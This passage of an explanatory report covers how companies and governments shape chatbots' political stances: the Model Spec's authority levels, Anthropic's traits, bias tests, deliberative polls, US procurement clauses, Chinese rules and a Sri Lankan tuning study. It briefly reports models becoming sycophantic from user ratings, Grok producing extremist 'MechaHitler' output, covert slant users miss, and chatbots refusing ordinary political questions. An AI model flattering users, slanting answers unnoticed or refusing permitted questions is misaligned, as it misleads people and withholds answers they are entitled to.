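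Another example is the question of whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. The approved answer gives the arguments for and against and leaves the decision to the reader. In the Washington Post's test eight months later, GPT-5.5 endorsed higher taxes. The Post's 30-word limit may partly explain this, but a written rule is weak evidence of what a model will say.

### Who can change the default

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority to determine which ones the model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI calls customers who build products on its models "developers." They are called app makers here, to distinguish them from the companies that train models.

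| Level | Who gives the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | App makers | OpenAI |
| User | People using the product | OpenAI and app makers |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Anyone, even by implication |

OpenAI also assigns each of its rules one of these levels. The objectivity rule is at user level, so a user can switch it off by asking for one side's case. Guidelines are weaker still, and a request for a realistic pirate voice implicitly cancels the one against swearing. Mowshowitz found this ranking essentially unchanged in the 2026 version.

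An app maker can override a model's default objectivity for everyone who uses its app. In OpenAI's example, an app maker tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is simply "no". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A campaign against the death penalty could build a similar chatbot, subject to OpenAI's policies on deception. Anthropic also allows this. Its rules on political balance cover its own products, and businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values.

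OpenAI defends this freedom on the grounds that app makers who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition may curb restrictions, which users notice, but it works less well against slant, which many participants in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues did not notice.

OpenAI has stricter rules for ChatGPT itself. It commits not to let customisation, personalisation or localisation override any rule above guideline level, except to comply with the law, and the objectivity rule is above that level. So a ChatGPT user in Jordan and one in Sweden should both get a balanced answer about homosexuality, perhaps with different local context, and OpenAI shouldn't tune either answer to the national majority's view. Under this policy, default answers shouldn't aim for cultural alignment as researchers usually measure it.

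The exception for legal compliance could matter a great deal in countries that restrict speech. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws. The commitment on localisation doesn't cover the rule that no topic is off limits, which is illustrated with a full answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre, because that rule is only a guideline. However, a separate rule against steering users forbids the model to avoid controversial topics in pursuit of its own agenda.

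Personalisation is harder to reconcile with the rules. The 2026 version adds guidance on using past chats and memories to understand what a person wants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it also adds a default on following relevant social norms. Days after the version's release, the Princeton audit found that ChatGPT's election answers moved slightly towards the user's own party when memory was on. A model that uses memory to address someone's main concern is using context as OpenAI intends. But if the answer also becomes more favourable to that person's party, the model has become less objective without anyone asking it to.

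### Anthropic's character traits

Anthropic calls its general statement of principles for Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec consists mostly of rules for action. He thinks the 2026 version of the Model Spec widened this difference, partly because OpenAI dropped its instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude on political topics: no unsolicited opinions, accurate facts, neutral vocabulary and respect for a range of views. Anthropic also wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's position in terms that side would recognise and support.

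To get this behaviour, Anthropic puts instructions in Claude's system prompt, which it can change without retraining the model. It also writes first-person descriptions of traits and, during post-training, rewards the model for answers that fit them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside more progressive views.

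Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how far a model should challenge people. According to one of Anthropic's traits for Claude, it isn't Claude's place to push people to question their perspectives on topics that might involve bias. OpenAI's 2025 rules described a model that is "not afraid to respectfully disagree with the user or challenge their thinking". Both companies want their models to be accurate, but a user who asks for help with an essay claiming that executions deter murder might get more resistance from a model that follows OpenAI's rules.

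Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should offer several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", but the rules also don't specify whose consensus counts. On the death penalty, for example, there is something close to an official consensus in the European Union and none in the United States.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models fully follow their company's rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time, and GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's Model Spec 79% of the time, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. The two scores measure compliance with different rules, so they don't show that Claude behaved better. In March 2026, OpenAI released its own test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes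 as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec as a whole. The suite doesn't specifically test political bias. With the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI repeated that its models do not yet fully reflect the rules.

### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's goal as AI that more people can understand and help shape. OpenAI pursues this partly by publishing the rules and inviting comments. Constantin reports that it asked people where they disagree with the balance in the latest version. But an open invitation mostly reaches people who follow OpenAI's announcements, and they may be as unrepresentative of its billion users as the early raters were.

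A Deliberative Poll deals with this problem by starting from a random sample. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. The organisers first survey the participants on a set of proposals. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, before taking the survey again. The second result is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the subject properly.

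In 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran such a poll about chatbots, called the Meta Community Forum, with 393 participants in the United States. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) lists the poll's six topics, including which perspectives a chatbot should offer, which sources it should draw on, and whether it should give everyone the same answers or personalise them.

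The participants didn't have to reach a compromise, because the poll only records how many of them support each proposal before and after discussion. This avoids pressure to agree, but it leaves the decision to Meta. If 60% of participants wanted standard answers and 40% wanted personal ones, Meta would still have to choose between following the majority and offering both. The opinion data also can't show whether Meta changed a model because of the forum.

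Companies could also consult far more people by having them discuss proposals with a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues tested how this compares with a Deliberative Poll. They had 4,088 Americans give their views on a set of proposals, talk to one of six models, and then give their views again. As a control, a quarter of the participants talked to the chatbot about travel instead. The 65 proposals came from the Meta forum and three polls on American politics.

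On average, people's opinions moved in similar directions whether they talked to a chatbot or deliberated with other people. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the proposals probably caused it. But the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 when people deliberated with each other in the original polls, while it practically didn't change after the chatbot conversations (+0.03).

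Participants' views on how chatbots should behave differed by an average of 1.30 points before and after the conversation, and their views on American politics by 0.94. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency in answering the same question twice, but 44% said the conversation had changed their views. A company that asked users for advice through its own chatbot would risk influencing the advice, especially on subjects people have thought little about, such as how a chatbot should choose its sources.

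### OpenAI's bias test

Both companies also test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts. OpenAI took 100 topics from American party platforms and cultural debates and wrote five questions on each: one neutral, two with a mild liberal or conservative slant, and two in emotionally charged language. The neutral question about the border with Mexico concerns its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one refers to "racist border militarization".

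GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI's older models scored up to 0.138, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but less objective on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones. The most common faults were expressing personal opinions, covering only one side and amplifying the user's stance, while refusals and dismissive language were rare.

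An overall score near 0.1 could mean that nearly every answer is slightly biased, or that one answer in ten is badly biased and the rest are fine. OpenAI says even its own reference answers didn't score 0, because the grading is strict.

OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses show signs of political bias. The total includes responses on nonpolitical topics, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 answered a political question, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

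### Anthropic's even-handedness test

Anthropic published its test a month later, having reported simpler, manual versions since February 2025. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite political positions, such as a persuasive essay for a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair is even-handed if both answers are about equally helpful, detailed and well supported, so three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

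| Model | Tested with its system prompt | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledge opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% | 31% | 9% |

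Anthropic treats the first four models as equally even-handed, since the gap between Gemini and Sonnet is only about 40 pairs. GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to the test set-up. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change the results, and it gave Claude one that asks for balance but gave GPT-5 none. But Gemini also had no system prompt, and it came first.

The test mainly measures whether a model serves both sides equally well, not whether its default answer is balanced. A model that writes equally excellent essays for keeping and for abolishing the death penalty gets full marks for even-handedness, even if it argues for abolition when a third user simply asks what the country should do. This probably explains how Grok could score 96% on the test in the same year that American readers judged its answers the most left-leaning of any major model's.

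Outsiders can check Anthropic's work more easily than OpenAI's, because Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, while OpenAI's post gives sample prompts and a simplified version of its instructions. Anthropic's post still contained a mistake, and eleven days after it appeared the company corrected the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%, which moved the model above Grok and Llama on that measure.

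### When a company's own model does the grading

In Free Systems, Andrew Hall compares these tests to students grading their own exams. Training that gave a model a political lean may also have left it unable to detect that lean in an answer, just as partisans rarely consider themselves biased. He also argues that even if the grades were accurate, the public would have little reason to trust them coming from the companies under scrutiny.

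Anthropic anticipated part of this objection by having GPT-5 grade some of the answers too. The two graders agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% for people in a similar exercise. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs passed. If both graders passed 89.5% of pairs, which is the average of the six scores in the table, they would agree on 81% by chance alone:

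0.895² + 0.105² = 0.81

An agreement of 92% is a little over halfway from there to perfect agreement.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains where the graders differed in a sample of 250 prompts. They differed most on Llama 4's responses. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude failed such pairs, as well as pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was much more persuasive. The graders disagreed about what even-handedness requires, and Claude's stricter standard is closer to how a user whose side got the weaker answer would judge the pair.

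Using GPT-5 as a second grader makes it unlikely that Claude simply favoured its own company, as does Claude's ranking of Gemini and Grok above itself. But a second grader doesn't correct for a political lean that both graders share. Most leading models lean the same way on American politics, so Claude and GPT-5 could agree that an answer is fair when a conservative reader would not.

Only human readers can test for that. Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for leaving them out, and their own survey allows a rough comparison. Liberals and conservatives differed most in their approval of default answers from GPT (a gap of 0.12) and Llama (0.11), the two families that came last in Anthropic's test. The gaps were narrower for Gemini (0.07), Claude (0.06) and Grok (0.01). The survey and the test mostly used different model versions, and five models are too few to prove anything,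 but the test's ranking seems to be more than an artefact of the grader. The survey gives less support to the high scores for even-handedness. Anthropic's and Google's models had scored at least 94%, but liberals still liked Claude's and Gemini's answers better than conservatives did.

### Changes made after complaints

Tests and written rules take months, but a company may change a model within days of a public complaint, with less predictable results.

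The clearest case is Grok, which Elon Musk vowed to make politically neutral. Hall writes in Free Systems that Musk then pushed through hasty changes, after which Grok embraced the label "MechaHitler" and expressed extreme views that few Americans would call neutral. American readers rated Grok as left-leaning that summer, so the changes did not reliably make its answers conservative or neutral either.

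A likely reason is that an instruction or a round of tuning affects many more answers than the ones it was meant to fix. Instructing a model to be less careful about offending people may fix an evasive answer about immigration but also remove whatever stopped the model from praising Hitler. A company that tests only the answers people complained about will miss the other changes until users find them.

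When Gemini gave an evasive answer comparing Hitler with Musk's memes, Google quickly fixed only that answer. A fix like this has few side effects, but it leaves the underlying problem, so a user who asks about Stalin may get a similarly evasive answer. Google also faced the opposite complaint, that it includes people where they don't belong, when its image generator angered many conservatives by drawing some of America's founders as Black. OpenAI tries to address false neutrality with rules. In one of its examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and the approved answer is "Yes".

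Users can also make a model worse without complaining. *SpecEval* recounts that OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users in training and found that they had made a model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with people. OpenAI then revealed more about how it evaluates its models. The ratings were probably sincere. Users liked being agreed with, but their combined ratings produced a model that many of them would have rejected if they had seen it described.

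### Who has most influence

OpenAI writes the Model Spec and alone can set root-level rules, so its staff have more authority over ChatGPT's default answers than anyone else outside government. The Model Spec ranks app makers next, followed by the people who use their apps, and paying subscribers rank no higher than other users. Users can ask for a different kind of answer in their own conversations, but that doesn't change the default for anyone else.

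The documents also reflect the developers' home country. OpenAI built its test from American party platforms and American English, and Anthropic says its own test focuses mainly on current American politics. OpenAI reports early signs that the same five kinds of bias appear in other regions. That would make the test usable there, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are fair in those regions. A model could score perfectly on both tests and still treat Jordanian views of family life as mistakes.

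Judging how much critics influence the companies takes more inference. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI lists protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm as one of its goals. Fortune (2025) describes complaints about bias as a business risk for the whole industry. At the time, a US government order against "woke AI" also affected which models agencies could buy. Stray and colleagues write that companies responded to the order by using neutrality tests to tune their models.

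The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* goes further and concludes from the trait about traditional values that Anthropic was adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States. The dates cast some doubt on this. The order came out in July 2025, but Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, and it was reporting bias tests by February 2025. However, Anthropic also says it regularly revises the traits, and it doesn't date each one, so it could have added this one after the order. Political pressure more plausibly explains why two rival companies published detailed bias tests within four months of the order than why they wanted balanced answers.

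OpenAI also gave its own reasons for moving towards fewer restrictions. When it announced an earlier revision of the Model Spec, it said that it explicitly embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary limits. That principle suits conservatives who complain about being lectured and OpenAI's customers, who want a product that does what they ask. The announcement doesn't show which group OpenAI had in mind, or whether its staff simply believed in the principle.

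Raters influence the model without setting the rules. They judge thousands of answers that no rule covers exactly, and tuning can make the model almost certain to give the kind of answer that only a small majority of them preferred. Neither company's bias test traces a slant back to the raters who may have caused it.

People outside these groups, such as Bugis speakers in Indonesia, have very little influence. Neither published test is designed around Indonesian politics, and a think tank in Washington is unlikely to take up their complaints. Like anyone else, they can comment on the Model Spec if they hear about it and can read it.

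## What governments demand of a model's values

Governments can shape a model's values by making rules for every chatbot offered to the public, as China does, or by refusing to buy models that don't meet their conditions, as the United States does. The US conditions bind only companies that want government contracts, but the government is a very large customer. Its agencies increasingly use language models, according to the Government Accountability Office, as cited by Lawfare.

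### The American order

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order that critics and supporters alike know by its title, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
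- Ideological neutrality: models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The only dogma the order names is DEI, which it defines to include distorting facts about race or sex, but also "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Avoiding these concepts can conflict with truth-seeking. In several experiments, American employers called back fewer applicants with typically Black names, and a model may need one of the listed concepts to report this accurately. A separate Brookings commentary describes the order as the inverse of President Biden's approach, which treated discrimination by AI systems as the danger.

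The order binds agencies directly and companies only through their contracts. Under it, the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. But Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that at the signing Trump encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

The order gives vendors more room than its title suggests. Suppose a model argues against the death penalty by default. If this is a side effect of its training data, the developer hasn't intentionally built in a judgement. If the developer did it on purpose, the vendor can still satisfy the order's neutrality principle by disclosing the judgement, for example in a published system prompt.

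### From the order to contract terms

The White House budget office turned the principles into instructions in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Every vendor of a language model must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts from opposite political sides. The guidance sets no passing score, exempts national security systems, and expires after two years unless the office extends it.

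Agencies then wrote contract terms of varying strictness. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, wrote three versions of its terms.

| Text | What the vendor must do | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows both principles | The vendor may have to pay for removing the model |
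| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Ensure that default answers don't promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint | The vendor must fix the model at its own cost, and the department may withhold payment or end the contract |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Ensure that the model follows both principles | As in March, but with a cap on the costs |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model factual, accurate and objective | The government may suspend the model at any time, and removal costs are capped at 25% of the order |

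The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes further than the presidential order, because a model can violate it through a lean in its default answers, even an unintended one. A model that argued against the death penalty would probably violate it. Read literally, the clause also rules out saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, since this disadvantages the viewpoint that he wasn't. But the clause requires factual answers too, and it doesn't rank the two requirements.

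The first draft of GSA's AI clause gave DEI as an example of a forbidden dogma, and the second dropped the example. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the second draft was stricter only on neutrality. The second draft also let the government test models unannounced, without revealing its benchmarks beforehand. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of this draft.

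The final version of the clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops the ban on partisan judgements and most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles". The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and vendors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its buyers that complying with the president's order was mandatory and gave them template contract language that they could adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

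### Whether any contract or model changed

Contract terms have changed, but there seems to be no public case of an agency dropping a model for breaking the neutrality principles. The best-known exclusion, that of Anthropic in early 2026, had a different cause. The government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after a dispute that Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces to the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". GSA also removed the company from its contract programmes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

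LexBlog reports that the Pentagon wants AI that is free of "ideological 'tuning'" and of usage limits beyond those set by law. On that view, a developer's own safety rules can count as a form of bias.

There is little evidence that the chatbots themselves changed. In autumn 2025, Brookings gave the Political Compass test and a 16-question Pew quiz to seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini, Grok, and two from conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. The researchers used the prompt wording from David Rozado's 2024 analysis so they could compare their results with his. They asked each question three times, each in a new chat, and took the most common answer. If a chatbot wouldn't choose, they pressed it up to five times.

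The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, except Grok, which had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass but was classed as an "establishment liberal" by Pew's quiz. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, probably had more to do with the shift than Washington did. In July 2025, Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic, and the next day's version gave low fertility instead.

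Deliberate tuning can have uneven results in conservative chatbots. Arya scored at the far right of Pew's scale, but its answers to 42.5% of the questions changed when the questions were repeated. Truth Search cited a handful of mostly conservative outlets but still scored on the left in both quizzes.

The Brookings researchers say such quizzes are imperfect measures that oversimplify people's beliefs and can't show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation. They add that keeping only the most common of three answers hides inconsistency. The quizzes also don't account for refusals. Gemini refused every question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, refused far more often than the version before it. If a company responded to political pressure by having its model say less, a quiz would not detect the change.

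The researchers ran their tests before the December guidance existed. The Washington Post ran its test in June 2026, three months after the agencies' deadline, and most of the leading chatbots still gave only left-leaning arguments in many answers. Neither the researchers nor the Post tested the versions that companies sell to agencies, which may run on different system prompts.

### China's rules

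China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The official list has twelve values, including democracy, freedom, harmony and patriotism, and few people anywhere would object to most of them. The measures restrict chatbots more through specific bans on content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the country's image.

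A 2024 technical standard turned these bans into tests. A developer needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer needs another 500 that the model should answer, and the model can refuse no more than 5% of those. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by having its model avoid politics altogether.

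When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, users found that it wouldn't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Subtler effects are harder to trace to the law. Bladon and Bent found that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 swung towards China in post-training, when a developer would apply such rules, but the other three Chinese models they tested didn't end up clearly on China's side. The differences that Buyl and colleagues found between Chinese models for the home market and for export could also come from the law, though companies adapt products to their customers anyway.

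The American guidance lets agencies ask vendors whether they changed a model to comply with another government's rules. American officials thus treat such rules as a possible source of bias, and Chinese officials could view the American order the same way.

### A model tuned to Sri Lankan values

A country can also try to add its own values to a model instead of banning others. Researchers in South Korea used large national surveys to test how well models match Korean values, in a project called KorNAT. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) went further and trained models for Sri Lanka. *LKValues* isn't a government project. Sri Lanka has no official list of national values, and a Chinese university laboratory led the work with Sri Lankan partners and Chinese public funding.

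The researchers first ran an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English, which 205 volunteers completed. They asked about 51 candidate values, some from international questionnaires and some generated by a language model, and labelled the 40 that more than half of respondents endorsed "Sri Lankan societal values". The margin of error near the 50% cutoff is about 5 percentage points, even at the lenient 85% confidence level they chose, so a few values may have passed or failed by chance. That margin also doesn't account for bias in who chose to take part.

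Next, the researchers used GPT-5-Mini to sort about 73,000 Sri Lankan news reports by value and turn the relevant ones into roughly 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports a value. They machine-translated these into Sinhala and trained three small models on 120,000 of them, mixed with 50,000 general exercises in Sinhala. To test the models, they wrote 1,000 questions that each present two statements and ask whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable.

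| Model and method | English, before → after | Sinhala, before → after | Unusable answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all parameters trained | 73% → 93% | 49% → 80% | 18% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, small add-on trained | 73% → 74% | 49% → 84% | 18% → 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, small add-on trained | 73% → 74% | 56% → 74% | 14% → 1% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, small add-on trained | 81% → 73% | 66% → 41% | 0.1% → 0.1% |

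Much of the improvement came from models learning to answer in the required form. The 9B model's overall accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.6%. If unusable answers counted as wrong, its accuracy on the usable ones was:

before: 64.5 / (100 − 13.75) = 74.8%

after: 73.6 / (100 − 1.2) = 74.5%

By this measure, it learned nothing about Sri Lankan values from training, but the fully trained 4B model improved from 74.6% of usable answers to 86.3%. Aya got worse, and Muthugala and colleagues suspect it needed different training settings.

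Several large models with no Sri Lankan training did better than all of the tuned ones. Google's Gemma 4 31B got 95% right and Grok 4.3 got 92%. The researchers acknowledge that many of the 40 values, such as health and generosity, are common everywhere, so the test probably measures a model's Sinhala and general good sense more than anything specific to Sri Lanka. Better Sinhala may still be the most useful result for small models that people can run cheaply.

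### Arguments for and against such demands

Public accountability is a good reason for a government to set terms for the models it buys. Someone who asks a benefits agency's chatbot a question can't switch to a competing agency, and voters can remove the officials who chose the chatbot but not the staff who wrote its rules. This argument best supports demanding disclosure, but under the American guidance, vendors give their documents to agencies and no one has to publish them.

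The broader argument is self-determination. If Sri Lankans do nothing, a few foreign companies and their raters will choose the default answers Sri Lankans read about marriage or religion. A country that writes its own school curriculum can reasonably claim some say in those answers.

Critics reply that governments will use vague standards against views they dislike. In August 2026, EPIC (2026) and three other civil liberties groups told GSA that its neutrality requirement was technically infeasible and that undefined terms would let an administration pressure developers to change their models. The final clause addressed part of this objection. But in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. A later administration could use the same words against a model that gives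 conservative arguments about climate policy.

American law gives the government wide freedom to specify what it buys, but less freedom to control what its suppliers say elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't make health groups it funded adopt its position on prostitution. A neutrality clause comes closer to what the Court prohibited if it changes the answers private customers get, which is more likely if a company retrains its main model than if it writes a separate system prompt for government agencies. China's rules raise a more serious censorship problem, because they govern what the public can read, and people there have no lawful domestic alternative.

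Defining values nationally can also exclude the values of minorities. About three quarters of Sri Lankans are Sinhalese. If 70% of them endorsed a value and nobody else did, it would have 52.5% support and count as Sri Lankan under the project's rule. If everyone in the minorities and a quarter of the Sinhalese endorsed a value, it would have about 44% support and fail. Muthugala and colleagues recognise that their threshold may exclude values that matter to fewer people. They surveyed speakers of Tamil, a language at the centre of the country's 26-year civil war, but have no Tamil training data yet, so the tuned models' improvements aren't available in Tamil.
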